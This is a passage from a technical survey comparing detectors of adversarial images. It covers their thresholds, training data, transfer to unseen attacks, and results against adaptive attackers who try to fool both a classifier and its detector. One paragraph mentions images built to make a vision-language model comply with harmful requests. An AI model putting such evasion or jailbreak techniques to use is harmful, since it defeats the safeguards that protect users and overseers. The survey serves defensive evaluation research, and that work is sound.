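Training and layer selection used no attack examples, but choosing the threshold with the best F1 did. Even with the same classifier and dataset, each of the four attacks can have a different threshold, but an operator has to pick one before knowing which attack will come.

With DkNN, an operator could have chosen a detection threshold using clean images alone. Flagging every image with a credibility below 5% should wrongly flag about 5% of clean images. Mizrahi and colleagues do not report results for such a rule.

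F1 also leaves the number of false alarms open. In a balanced test,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{1 + \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{FPR}}$$

U-CAN with DkNN averages an F1 of 83.2 against AutoAttack. A detector could get that score by catching 75% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagging 5% of clean images, or by catching nearly all adversarial examples and wrongly flagging 40% of clean images. Most operators could not use the second detector. Higher F1 scores put a tighter limit on the false-positive rate, which cannot exceed 9.4% at an F1 of 95.5.

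### Six ImageNet classes and long training

The ImageNet results cover only six randomly chosen classes with 1,050 images each. The full competition dataset has 1,000 classes, and many, such as similar breeds of dog, are hard to tell apart. Six class centres can easily be far from each other, so an attack has to move an image a long way to change its label. With 1,000 classes, a much smaller move might be enough. Mizrahi and colleagues ask whether U-CAN could handle an attack that aims for the class nearest to the predicted one. The other datasets have 10 and 45 classes, so results on them don't settle this.

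Training is slow for networks of this size. The auxiliary blocks took up to 1,500 passes through the training data, compared with 250 for the classifiers, which started from pretrained weights. Mizrahi and colleagues suspect that training is slow because all the blocks are trained at once and their losses have to be balanced against each other, particularly the losses of blocks on early layers. Training fewer blocks might help, but the layers are selected only after all the blocks are trained.

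All the attacks in these tests target only the classifier. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* included an attack designed to avoid rejection, and Papernot and McDaniel tested attacks on DkNN itself. Mizrahi and colleagues did not run a comparable test on U-CAN combined with either method. An attacker who knew about the auxiliary blocks could compute gradients through them as easily as through the classifier and try to move the image towards the same wrong class at every layer the detector checks.

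## Detectors that use neither attack data nor a contrastive encoder

U-CAN looks for traces of an attack in the classifier's own layers, but it requires training additional networks with class labels and a margin loss. Yun and colleagues also use the classifier's layers in their detector, RLT (Recovery and Logit Testing), which needs no labels, no contrastive or margin loss and no separate image encoder. They compare it directly with BEYOND. Two earlier detectors, from 2021 and 2023, use quite different methods, although the 2023 one depends on attacked images.

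### Where an attack grows inside the classifier

An attack has to turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the classifier's output. Yun and colleagues hypothesise that most of this growth happens at a few steps from one layer to the next. To measure it, they run a clean image and an altered version through the classifier and compare the two at every layer. Let d_k be the squared distance between the two versions at layer k, divided by the number of values in that layer. The amplification at each step is

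$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the distances at five successive layers are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.90 and 1.08, the amplifications are 2, 1.5, 30 and 1.2. The third step accounts for 86% of their sum.

Yun and colleagues measured how much each step amplified harmless changes (random crops, flips and noise) and set that step's limit at three standard deviations above the average. They tested four classifiers on each of three datasets. At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked images, but for 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of the total amplification in attacked images. They don't give that share for harmless changes, so their evidence that attacks cause unusually large amplification is stronger than their evidence that the amplification is unusually concentrated in one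 step.

The hypothesis also fits some attacks better than others. Nearly all PGD images exceeded a limit, but only about 76% of C&W images and 80% of AutoAttack images did.

### Reconstructing earlier layers from the last one

A detector never sees the clean original, so it cannot compute these amplifications. The recovery test uses a substitute that needs only one image.

1. Run the image through the classifier and record the output of each intermediate layer.
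2. Pass the last of these outputs to several small recovery networks. Each one has learned from clean images to reconstruct one earlier layer.
3. Compute the squared error between each layer's actual output and its reconstruction.
4. Combine the size of the errors and their concentration into one score.

Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a panda "bus". The last layer now resembles that of a bus, so the recovery networks reconstruct earlier layers typical of a bus. If the actual earlier layers still look like those of a panda, the errors are large.

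With n reconstructed layers and errors e₁, …, e_n, the score is

$$\mathrm{RT} = \big(\log n - H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\big)\cdot \log \bar{e}$$

where ē is the average error. The entropy H is highest when all errors are equal, which makes the first factor zero. Four errors of 2 therefore give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, with the same average, give about 0.78.

The first factor, which represents the idea of a few large shifts, contributes little. Removing it lowers the recovery test's average AUROC over five attacks from 96.4 to 95.4, whereas removing the size of the errors lowers it to 86.4. On CIFAR-10, the largest amplification occurred most often between the last intermediate layer and the class scores, which the recovery test does not cover. Good detection results therefore support the hypothesis only weakly.

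Yun and colleagues prove that the reconstruction error at a layer must grow if an attack moves the layer's output by more than the distance the reconstruction moves plus twice the largest reconstruction error on clean inputs. An attack that moves the output and its reconstruction together can escape the test.

### Testing whether the prediction is stable

The class scores, or logits, can't be reconstructed from a later layer because there isn't one, so a second test covers them. Like BEYOND, this test alters the image and checks whether the label stays the same. It uses the classifier itself rather than a separate encoder, and a few learned alterations rather than BEYOND's fixed set of 50. Each alteration initially leaves the image unchanged. Training on clean images then adjusts it to change the intermediate layers' outputs as much as possible without changing the prediction.

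For each alteration, the score is

$$\log(H \cdot \Delta\ell) - \log(\Delta z)$$

and the test averages the results. H is the entropy of the original prediction, which is high when the classifier is unsure. Δz is the average squared change in the intermediate layers. Δℓ is the squared distance between the original label, treated as certain, and the class probabilities for the altered image.

If the classifier labels a clean photograph "panda" and gives its altered copy probabilities of 0.9 for "panda" and 0.1 for "bear", Δℓ is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it labels an attacked panda photograph "bus" but gives the altered copy 0.3 for "bus" and 0.7 for "panda", Δℓ is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. With H at 0.3 and Δz at 2 in both cases, the scores are −5.8 and −1.9. A higher score is more suspicious.

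The two tests complement each other. As the perturbation budget grows, the recovery test generally improves and the logit test often gets worse.

### Combining and calibrating the tests

The two scores have different scales, so RLT converts each to a percentile among clean images and then to the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. It squares both values and adds them. A recovery score at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96 and adds 3.84 to the sum, while a logit score at the median adds 0. Because the values are squared, an unusually low score counts as much as an unusually high one. This matters for the recovery test because its logarithm is negative when the average error is below 1, and concentrated errors then lower the score.

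Calibration requires three separate sets of clean images. On CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues used 40,000 images to train the recovery networks and alterations, 5,000 to compute percentiles and another 5,000 to set the threshold. For a false-positive rate of 5%, they sorted the scores of the last 5,000 images and took the 4,751st as the threshold. This limits the expected rate to 5% if future clean images come from the same source. On 5,000 further images they measured 5.58%, which is compatible with 5% given the sample size.

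This procedure uses no attacked images, but it is less clear whether any were used to choose the layers. Each test covers all layers from a chosen starting layer onwards. Yun and colleagues describe separate starting layers for the two tests as "optimal" and judge them by AUROC on attacked test images. Using the same starting layer for both tests lowered the average AUROC by 0.8 to 1.3 points, and the AUROC against PGD by up to 3.6. If the main results rely on the separate starting layers, the detector was tuned with attack data, though not trained on it.

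### The comparison with BEYOND

The table gives AUROC as a percentage, against attackers unaware of the detector. The perturbation budget is about 13/255 for FGSM and about 5/255 for PGD.

| Dataset and attack | Recovery test | Logit test | RLT | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 99.93 | 97.50 | 99.85 | 98.89 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 99.99 | 99.60 | 99.99 | 99.16 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 85.38 | 97.47 | 95.95 | 99.27 |
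| ImageNet, FGSM | 94.31 | 96.18 | 97.60 | 97.59 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 99.99 | 97.89 | 99.99 | 96.26 |
| ImageNet, C&W | 92.18 | 94.06 | 91.19 | 95.46 |

RLT leads clearly against PGD on ImageNet, and BEYOND leads clearly against Square Attack on CIFAR-10 and against C&W on ImageNet. Combining the tests does worse against C&W on ImageNet than using either one alone.

The two detectors were probably not tested on the same attacked images. Yun and colleagues almost certainly copied their CIFAR-10 figures for BEYOND from He and colleagues' 2024 paper, since every digit matches, including the standard deviations over five runs. Both teams used the same classifier design and stated the same budgets, but each would have made its own adversarial examples, perhaps with differently trained copies of the classifier. A lead of a point or less is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better.

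Both teams also report true-positive rates at 5% FPR for a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but with different classifiers.

| Attack | RLT (ResNet-110) | BEYOND (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.84% | 86.16% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 82.80% |
| C&W | 90.46% | 91.48% |
| AutoAttack | 88.86% | 93.42% |

RLT does much better on PGD and slightly worse on the other three. The different classifiers could account for some of this, so neither table shows which detector is better.

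RLT's AutoAttack results also conflict with each other. Even at a false-positive rate of 50%, it detects only 93.87% of AutoAttack images. Its reported rates imply an AUROC of at most 96.2, but the main comparison lists 99.99 for the same dataset, classifier design and stated budget. If the lower figure is right, BEYOND outperforms RLT on AutoAttack too.

RLT works with other convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100, its average AUROC over FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack was between 97.3 and 99.0 for each of four such networks. It did less well with a vision transformer on the same dataset, with an AUROC of 88.2 against FGSM and 84.5 against PGD, although it detected C&W almost perfectly.

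### How much each detector adds to the classifier

In the comparison by Yun and colleagues, BEYOND adds 11.91 times as many parameters as the ResNet-110 classifier has, while RLT adds 1.49 times as many (2.59 million). RLT could be much smaller. In a separate PGD test, recovery networks with about 75,000 parameters in total, 4% of the classifier's size, reached an AUROC of 99.6, compared with 99.8 for the largest version.

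The ratio of 11.91 is high partly because the ResNet-110 has only 1.73 million parameters. A ResNet-50, a more typical classifier for ImageNet, has about 25.6 million. The SimSiam encoder that Yun and colleagues list in their cost analysis has 38.2 million, only about 1.5 times as many as the ResNet-50.

The difference in computation is probably larger than reported. The published figures are 0.491 billion operations for RLT and 0.715 billion for BEYOND, but BEYOND's 51 passes through its encoder would take about 36 billion. RLT's figure may also be too low, because each alteration requires another pass through the classifier. With four alterations, RLT should still need only a little over a billion operations.

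### Reconstructing the classifier's explanations

*Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (Ko and Lim, 2021) also uses reconstruction errors, but it reconstructs a saliency map rather than a layer. The map explains the model's prediction by showing how strongly the predicted class's score responds to a small change in each pixel.

A small network for each class learns to compress the maps of clean images to 64 numbers and rebuild them. If an attack makes the classifier label a 3 as an 8, the detector passes the image's map to the network for 8. That network has learned only from maps of clean images the classifier labels 8, so it should rebuild the unfamiliar map badly. The detector flags the image if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold for that class.

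Ko and Lim tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At a perturbation budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 26/255), the average AUROC was 95.8 against FGSM and 99.4 against both PGD and an iterative variant of FGSM with momentum. The same networks detected all three attacks without training on any of them. But MNIST digits are small, centred and on a plain background, so their saliency maps probably vary much less than those of photographs. The results don't show that such a simple reconstruction would work on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

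### Changing the classifier's training loss

In *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023) retrain the classifier so that attacks show up in its raw class scores, without adding a network. With ordinary training, an attacker can change a label by lowering the correct class's score or raising a wrong one. Their training loss pushes all wrong-class scores towards the same value, which makes them hard to raise.

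A clean image of a panda might then score 12 for "panda" and about 0 for every other class. An attack that lowers the panda score to 1 leaves no class with a high score. The detector flags an image if its highest score is too low, or if its lowest score is unusually low.

On CIFAR-10, the detector detected between 93.9% and 100% of FGSM, BIM and PGD images at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, with a reported false-positive rate of 2.5%. It detected 78.8% of images from a version of DeepFool with no limit on perturbation size.

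Chyou and colleagues' published detector uses attack data in training, although they call the method unsupervised. They attack 10% of the images in every training batch with a form of PGD. Without those images, the detection rate fell from 94.2% to 23.5% against PGD and from 99.9% to 0.2% against DeepFool with a budget of 8/255. The false-positive rate also fell, from 2.5% to zero, so a less strict threshold might recover some of the lost detections.

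The reported false-positive rate is probably too low as well. Chyou and colleagues set the thresholds on CIFAR-10 test data and tested only images that the classifier labelled correctly. The classifier was about 86% accurate, so this excluded roughly 14% of clean images. They report that misclassified images tend to have much lower top scores, and the detector flags images with low top scores.

### Contrastive training, extra computation or a second network

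RLT's results suggest that a detector can do well against several standard attacks without a self-supervised encoder. They can't show how much the encoder contributes to BEYOND's performance, because the two detectors also differ in their scores, their alterations and the network they examine. Isolating the effect of the encoder's training requires holding the rest fixed, as CADet did when comparing contrastive and supervised encoders. Both encoders in that comparison used the same network design and number of copies, and contrastive training still helped greatly, so the gain can't be explained by extra computation or the presence of a second network.

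There is no such evidence for BEYOND, because He and colleagues tried only self-supervised encoders. BEYOND's label test could plausibly work with any second classifier that the attack does not fool, regardless of its training method.

More computation helps some detectors but not others. BEYOND improved with up to 50 copies, while RLT's logit test did about as well with one alteration as with four. RLT may need less computation because it examines the network under attack, and a successful attack must change something in that network. A detector with a separate encoder can detect the attack only if the perturbation also affects the encoder or the encoder's label disagrees with the classifier's.

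A second network may still detect attacks that are hard to detect from the classifier's layers. That would be consistent with BEYOND's lead on Square Attack, where RLT's recovery test is weakest. Testing whether contrastive training is responsible for that lead would require replacing BEYOND's encoder with a supervised network of the same size and running both versions on the same attacked images.

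## Tests on attacks the detector has not seen

An attacker may use an attack that did not exist when the developer trained the detector. Researchers simulate this by training a detector on some attacks and testing it on others. They also train a second version on all the attacks, to separate failures caused by missing examples from failures caused by attacks that are hard to detect. A detector trained without attack data scores the same in both conditions because it has no attacks to leave out. Researchers can therefore judge its quality by how high it scores, but not by whether its score stays the same.

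He et al. tested BEYOND and several older detectors in this way. Two of the older ones, the latent neighbourhood graph (LNG) and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), learn from attacked images.

### How LNG and LID use attacked images

LNG comes from *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021). The detector stores embeddings of both clean and attacked images. It computes the embedding of a new image, finds similar stored embeddings and links them in a graph according to their distances. A small graph neural network then uses the graph to classify the new image as clean or attacked.

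The detector uses attacked images both as entries in the store and as training examples for the network. If all the attacked images in the store were made with C&W, a new image attacked with C&W is likely to have some of them as neighbours. PGD might move an image to a region where the store has only clean images, and the network would then be unlikely to flag it.

LID depends on attacked images less directly. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight, so the rate of growth reveals the number of dimensions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, apply this idea to the distances r₁, …, r_k from an image x to its k nearest neighbours:

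$$\text{estimated dimension of } x = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

Four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an estimated dimension of 1.7. Four at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 10.5, because most of the volume of a ball in a space with many dimensions is near its outer edge.

Clean images occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space of possible images. An attack can change every pixel and so push an image out of that part, to a point whose neighbours lie in several different directions. Ma and colleagues found that attacked images had significantly higher estimates of local intrinsic dimensionality than clean ones, and that the gap widened in the deeper layers of the classifier.

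The detector can compute these estimates without attacked images, but it needs them to learn how to combine the estimates from all the layers into one decision. It trains a classifier on clean images, attacked images and images with random noise of the same size as the attack, labelling the noisy images as harmless. The weight the classifier gives each layer therefore depends on the attacks in the training set, and a different attack may be detectable in other layers.

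Ma and colleagues suggested that a detector trained on a simple attack could also catch more complex ones. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective when the attacker had made the adversarial examples on another network. An attack can therefore be new to a detector that has seen its algorithm before, if the examples were made on a different network.

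### BEYOND against LNG on CIFAR-10

In the unseen condition, He and colleagues trained LNG and LID only on C&W images. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for the four attacks left out of training.

| Detector | Attacks in training | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNG | All | 99.88 | 91.39 | 84.03 | 98.82 |
| LNG | C&W | 98.51 | 63.14 | 58.47 | 94.71 |
| LID | All | 73.56 | 67.95 | 56.25 | 85.93 |
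| LID | C&W | 71.15 | 61.27 | 55.57 | 66.11 |
| DkNN | None | 61.50 | 51.18 | 52.11 | 59.51 |
| BEYOND | None | 98.89 | 99.29 | 99.18 | 99.29 |

BEYOND leads LNG by 36 points on PGD when LNG is trained only on C&W. Training LNG on all the attacks, including PGD, cuts the lead to 8 points, so most of the original lead comes from the examples LNG was missing.

Without the other attacks in training, LNG loses 28 points on PGD and 26 on AutoAttack, but only about 1 on FGSM and 4 on Square Attack. Two of AutoAttack's four parts are versions of PGD, so the two large losses may well reflect the same weakness. Square Attack is also part of AutoAttack, so the four columns are not independent tests.

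Training a detector without attacks is not enough to make it reliable. DkNN, which is trained this way, performs equally well on seen and unseen attacks, but it barely beats chance on PGD and AutoAttack.

Some of the older detectors may have had poor settings in this comparison. LID's AUROC against C&W is 55.60 even with C&W in its training data, whereas it averaged about 92 over three attacks in CADet's ImageNet tests. The detector from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, listed here as Hu after one of its authors, has an AUROC of 58.55 against PGD, compared with 84.31 in CADet's tests. The datasets and classifiers differ, but gaps this large make BEYOND's lead over these two detectors hard to interpret, while the comparison of LNG with itself is more reliable.

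Abusnaina and colleagues reported that LNG detected small perturbations from unseen attacks. This does not necessarily contradict the low scores, because the result may depend on which attack the detector was trained on, and He and colleagues trained it only on C&W.

### SimCat: learning from a handful of attacked images

*Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) presents SimCat, which lets a developer use a few examples of an attack without building a whole detector around them. A frozen SimCLR encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant and flags the image if the total is positive.

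Only the 2,048 weights and the constant have to be learned, so a few examples help a lot. Li, Angelov and Suri list SimCat among the unsupervised detectors in their comparison, but only its encoder needs no attacked images, and the detector as a whole cannot work without them.

Moayeri and Feizi tested SimCat on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, and on ImageNet with eight attacks:

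- two versions of PGD, one with an L2 budget and one with an L∞ budget
- C&W
- PPGD and LPA, which limit the change by an estimate of how visible it is to people
- StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly
- ReColor, which alters its colours
- a JPEG attack, which alters the frequency values used in image compression

The table shows detection accuracy for different numbers of attacked training images per attack, each paired with a clean counterpart. The figures in brackets are the gains over the same linear classifier on a ResNet-50 trained with class labels.

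| Attacked images per attack | SVHN, PGD with L∞ budget | ImageNet, all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.3% (+15.0) | – |
| 5 | 82.5% (+13.9) | 68.5% (+6.4) |
| 25 | 92.4% (+9.9) | 74.3% (+7.4) |
| 50 | 94.2% (+8.4) | 76.5% (+5.3) |
| 100 | – | 79.2% (+4.4) |

(The paper's abstract claims more than 85% for five pairs of SVHN images, but its detailed results give 82.5%.)

Both encoders are ResNet-50s, so this comparison isolates the effect of contrastive training, as CADet's does. The gain is smaller than CADet's and shrinks on SVHN as the number of examples grows. Contrastive features seem to help most when attacked images are scarce.

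Moayeri and Feizi also ran two tests on unseen attacks with ImageNet. In the first, they trained SimCat on 100 examples of a single attack and tested it on the other seven. In the second, they trained it on 20 examples of each of seven attacks and tested it on the eighth.

| Attack | Accuracy on the other seven after learning only this one | Accuracy on this one after learning the other seven |
|---|---|---|
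| PGD, L2 | 68.8% | 71.1% |
| PGD, L∞ | 67.9% | 76.6% |
| PPGD | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| LPA | 69.2% | 80.1% |
| C&W | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| ReColor | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| StAdv | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| JPEG | 50.2% | 79.4% |
| Average | 64.7% | 71.1% |

Adding more kinds of attack helps more than adding more examples of one attack. With five examples of each of seven attacks, 35 in all, the average on the left-out attack was 66.5%, higher than with 100 examples of one attack.

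The averages are still low, given that guessing gives 50%. An accuracy of 71% could mean that the detector catches 71 of 100 attacked images and wrongly flags 29 of 100 clean ones. Accuracy on C&W is at chance when that attack is left out, and increasing the examples of the other attacks from 5 to 20 each did not help. This may be because C&W searches for the smallest change that works, while most of the other attacks used the largest of three budgets.

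Transfer between two attacks can also work in only one direction. A detector trained on the JPEG attack does no better than guessing on the others, although detectors trained on the others catch JPEG attacks fairly well. Training on a single attack, such as C&W in the test of LNG, is therefore a weak basis for judging how well a detector generalises.

### FeatureLens: good transfer from simple image statistics

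Some recent detectors that train on attacks transfer much better to unseen attacks. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each image with 51 hand-designed numbers and gives them to a small conventional classifier. Nine numbers describe how the image's energy divides between coarse and fine detail. Another 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, two cover edges and texture, and the last is an MMD score for the image's distance from a set of normal images. The detector does not use the internals of the classifier it protects.

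Yang and colleagues trained the FeatureLens detector on one attack at a time, using FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. They report that with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, it averaged 95.22% accuracy over 16 combinations of training and test attacks. Two rival detectors averaged about 84% and 85%. When the training and test attacks were the same, FeatureLens with XGBoost reached at least 99.5%.

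Yang and colleagues say that the training and test attacks differ in all 16 combinations, but four attacks allow only 12 such pairs. The other four combinations appear to use a mixed test set that contains all four attacks, including the one the detector trained on. The average is therefore probably a little too high as a measure of how well the detector catches unseen attacks.

A detector can also lose accuracy on a new attack because its threshold no longer fits, even when its scores still separate the attack from clean images. After training on PGD, FeatureLens had an accuracy of only 91.60% on C&W, but its AUROC was 99.80%, which is close to perfect separation. With an AUROC that high, some threshold must keep both the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks at or below 4.5%, so an accuracy of at least 95.5% was possible. Much of the loss therefore came from using a threshold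 suited to PGD. A developer could avoid part of this problem by setting the threshold on clean images, as He and colleagues do.

These results weaken the case that only detectors trained without attack data can handle new attacks. They do not settle it, because the simple statistics could have reached such high accuracy by picking up something other than the attacks. For instance, if the clean and attacked images were resized or saved differently, the detector might have learned that difference, which would carry over to every attack. Repeating the test with identical processing for both groups would rule this out.

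### Replacing the classifier

A detector can fail even on familiar attacks after a developer replaces the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) studied this in *GraphRectify* with a detector that reads four intermediate stages of the classifier. They trained it on clean images and images attacked with PGD. One of its losses is contrastive, but that loss pushes attacked images away from clean ones, so training the detector requires attack data.

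Without retraining, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.299 on a different classifier, which is far worse than guessing. A new detector trained from scratch reached 0.840. GraphRectify reached 0.877 by keeping the core of the old detector and training small networks to translate the new classifier's features for that core.

The translation also required attacked images. With only 1% of the usual training data for the new classifier, starting from scratch worked better (0.789 against 0.764). GraphRectify also has to run the old classifier alongside the new one.

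CADet would avoid this problem because it uses only its own encoder. BEYOND uses the classifier's label but none of its internal features, so a developer would mainly have to reset the thresholds on clean images. U-CAN and RLT use features from the classifier's layers, so they would need to be retrained.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used four attacks in their final tests, but these provide little evidence about how the detector handles unseen attack families. All four use the classifier's gradients within the same L∞ budget of 8/255, and one is PGD with 20 steps instead of the 10 used in training.

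### Attack names and attack families

An attack missing from the training data may still closely resemble one in it. FGSM, PGD and most of AutoAttack use the classifier's gradients, so AutoAttack is an easier test for a detector trained on PGD than an attack that changes an image's colour or shape.

The main tests of CADet, BEYOND and U-CAN focus on small changes that can spread over the whole image. Li, Angelov and Suri include JSMA, which alters only a few pixels, but give no separate result for it. SimCat is tested on a wider range of attacks, and its results for StAdv and ReColor suggest that SimCLR embeddings also respond to spatial and colour changes. However, a linear classifier trained on attacks may use information that CADet's similarity score ignores.

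Adversarial patches are a much larger departure. They are visible patterns, often printed as stickers, that fool a classifier when they appear in the picture. A patch covers a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained detectors on one patch and tested them on nine others. Each detector passes features from VGG-16 or a vision transformer to a simple classifier. The table gives the average accuracy of the combination of features and classifier that did best on known patches, and of the one that did best on new patches. AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers, and SGD here means a linear classifier trained in small steps.

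| Patches in the test | Best combination | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | VGG-16 with AdaBoost | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Different from training | Vision transformer with SGD | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The best detector for known patches was not the best for new ones, so choosing a detector by its results on known attacks can mean picking the wrong one. Accuracy on new patches also depended on which patch was used for training. On ImageNet, the vision transformer with SGD averaged 84% with the best training patch and 73% with the worst. Adding random noise to the test images reduced accuracy on new patches by another 5 to 6 points.

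Accuracy fell by about 20 points even though all ten attacks belong to the same family, so a family name is only a rough guide to how similar two attacks look to a detector. Lu and colleagues' result for LID is another example, since they used the same attack and changed only the network used to create the images.

These patch detectors all learned from attacked images, so their results cannot show how CADet or BEYOND would perform. BEYOND may have difficulty with patches because its mathematical argument assumes a small perturbation that augmentation weakens, and Kumar and Agarwal note that patches keep working after rotation and movement. If a patch gives most of the copies the same wrong label, BEYOND's label test will miss it. But some random crops may cut the patch out, and those copies would then disagree with the rest.

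Yang and colleagues also tested FeatureLens on images designed to make a model that answers questions about pictures (a vision-language model) comply with harmful requests. FeatureLens detected these images with 86.82% accuracy at a budget of 16/255 and 98.20% with no limit on the change. But Yang and colleagues split the images into training and test sets, so the detector may have trained on this attack.

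### Attack data behind design choices

A detector trained only on clean images can still benefit from attacked ones if they are used to choose its settings. For example, He and colleagues justify BEYOND's use of 50 copies by how well it detects PGD attacks with different numbers of copies. Choosing the number this way probably made little difference to the results, because a developer with no attacked images could use as many copies as computing power allowed.

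Other choices matter more, such as RLT's starting layers, which Yun and colleagues compared on attacked images. U-CAN uses attack data even more directly, to set its thresholds.

What developers already know about attacks can also influence a detector's design. Yang and colleagues chose to measure fine detail because adversarial perturbations tend to add to it. Researchers who abandon an early version of a detector because it misses PGD images have used PGD to design the next one, even if they never train it on PGD images. Published papers rarely record such decisions, so it is hard to tell how much they contribute.

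A stricter test would use different attacks for development and final evaluation. Researchers could develop a detector with FGSM and PGD, fix its augmentations, layers and thresholds, and then test it once on patches, spatial changes and recolouring. They could run the same test on detectors trained with and without attack data. In either case, a large drop in performance on the new attacks would suggest that the detector had relied heavily on FGSM and PGD.

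## Results against attackers who know the detector

Even good results on new attack families are weak evidence that a detector would withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Standard attacks are designed only to fool the classifier, while adaptive attacks search for images that fool both the classifier and the detector. If a detector catches most standard attacks, such images may not exist, or the tests may not have searched for them.

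In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors and concluded that the properties those detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues found that thirteen published defences failed under stronger tests.

### What a fair test requires

Any attack gives only an upper limit on a defence's robustness, because a better attack might succeed more often. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) argue in *Learning to Verify* that a credible evaluation should therefore attack each detector directly, check that every altered image stays within the perturbation budget, and report how often the attack fools the classifier. If that rate is missing, readers can't tell whether a detector did well only because the attack was weak.

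Some defences also contain calculations that hide the gradients an attacker needs, so they resist gradient-based attacks without being secure. One way to check an attack is to raise the perturbation budget until the attack should always succeed. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. An attack that passes this check may still be weak at smaller budgets.

Papers summarise the outcome as a bypass rate or as robust accuracy. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly, fools the classifier with 900 of them, and gets 450 of those past the detector. The bypass rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%. Robust accuracy is 55%, because the other 550 images either failed to fool the classifier or were caught by the detector.

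### Which detectors have faced an adaptive attack

The results for CADet come from attacks on a separate classifier, so they do not show what happens when an attacker targets CADet's encoder. The attacks in the later benchmark targeted the network that supplied the features, but the benchmark used a version of CADet without a contrastive encoder.

Li, Angelov and Suri report results for seven standard attacks, none designed to evade a detector. The U-CAN results come from attacks on the classifier alone. He et al. write that an attacker with full knowledge can bypass DkNN, one of the two detectors U-CAN was paired with. U-CAN's tighter clusters might make this harder, but the published scores don't show whether they do.

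BEYOND and RLT have both faced adaptive attacks, as has SimCat, which needs attacked images for training.

### BEYOND and RLT under attack

He et al. tested BEYOND with Orthogonal-PGD, an attack other researchers built to evaluate detectors. Yun et al. later used the same attack on RLT, which looks for inconsistencies between the classifier's own layers. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A perturbation budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255.

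| Defence | 0.01, 5% FPR | 0.01, 50% FPR | 8/255, 5% FPR | 8/255, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 98.81% | 13.80% | 48.20% |
| RLT | 75.40% | 99.58% | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| BEYOND with adversarially trained classifier | 96.30% | 99.30% | 94.50% | 97.80% |

BEYOND performs well at the small budget, but at 8/255 the attacker succeeds with 86% of images. Even with a false-alarm rate of 50%, BEYOND stops slightly fewer than half of the attacks at 8/255, which is worse than flagging half of all images at random. Four older detectors did worse than BEYOND, with a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate.

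RLT's 33.70% overstates its robustness. When Yun and colleagues aimed an attack at its combined score, robust accuracy at the same budget and false-positive rate fell to between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on the attack's settings. The lowest average robust accuracy came from a setting at the end of the range they tried, so a wider search might lower it further. They acknowledge that the attack substantially stresses RLT and that stronger attacks remain untested.

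RLT also kept a robust accuracy of 97.62% against an attack that uses no gradients, only queries to the classifier. That attack did not target the detector, so the result is little help in judging whether RLT hides gradients from an attacker who does.

Using more copies helps BEYOND against unaware attackers, but He and colleagues found that adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255 were less effective when it used fewer. They suggest that a small set of copies is more varied, which makes it harder for an attack to satisfy all of them at once. A developer who chooses 50 copies because that catches the most standard PGD images may therefore make the detector easier for adaptive attackers to evade.

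Yun and colleagues appear to have copied BEYOND's figures here too, and Collaert and colleagues tested BEYOND only against attackers unaware of the detector, so neither paper adds an independent adaptive test.

### Do BEYOND's two tests pull in opposite directions?

He et al. argue that BEYOND resists these attacks because changes that help an attacker pass one of its tests make the other harder to pass. To pass the label test, the attacker has to change the image enough for most of its altered copies to get the wrong label. But the embedding test, they argue, requires a change small enough that the copies' embeddings barely move.

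The argument has a gap because it relies on how far the copies move from the embedding of the clean image, which the detector never sees. The detector compares the copies with the attacked original, which has also moved, so it finds nothing if both shift in nearly the same way, however far they move. An attacker therefore needs a change that survives augmentation, and it need not be small. Such a change would also help to give the copies the wrong label.

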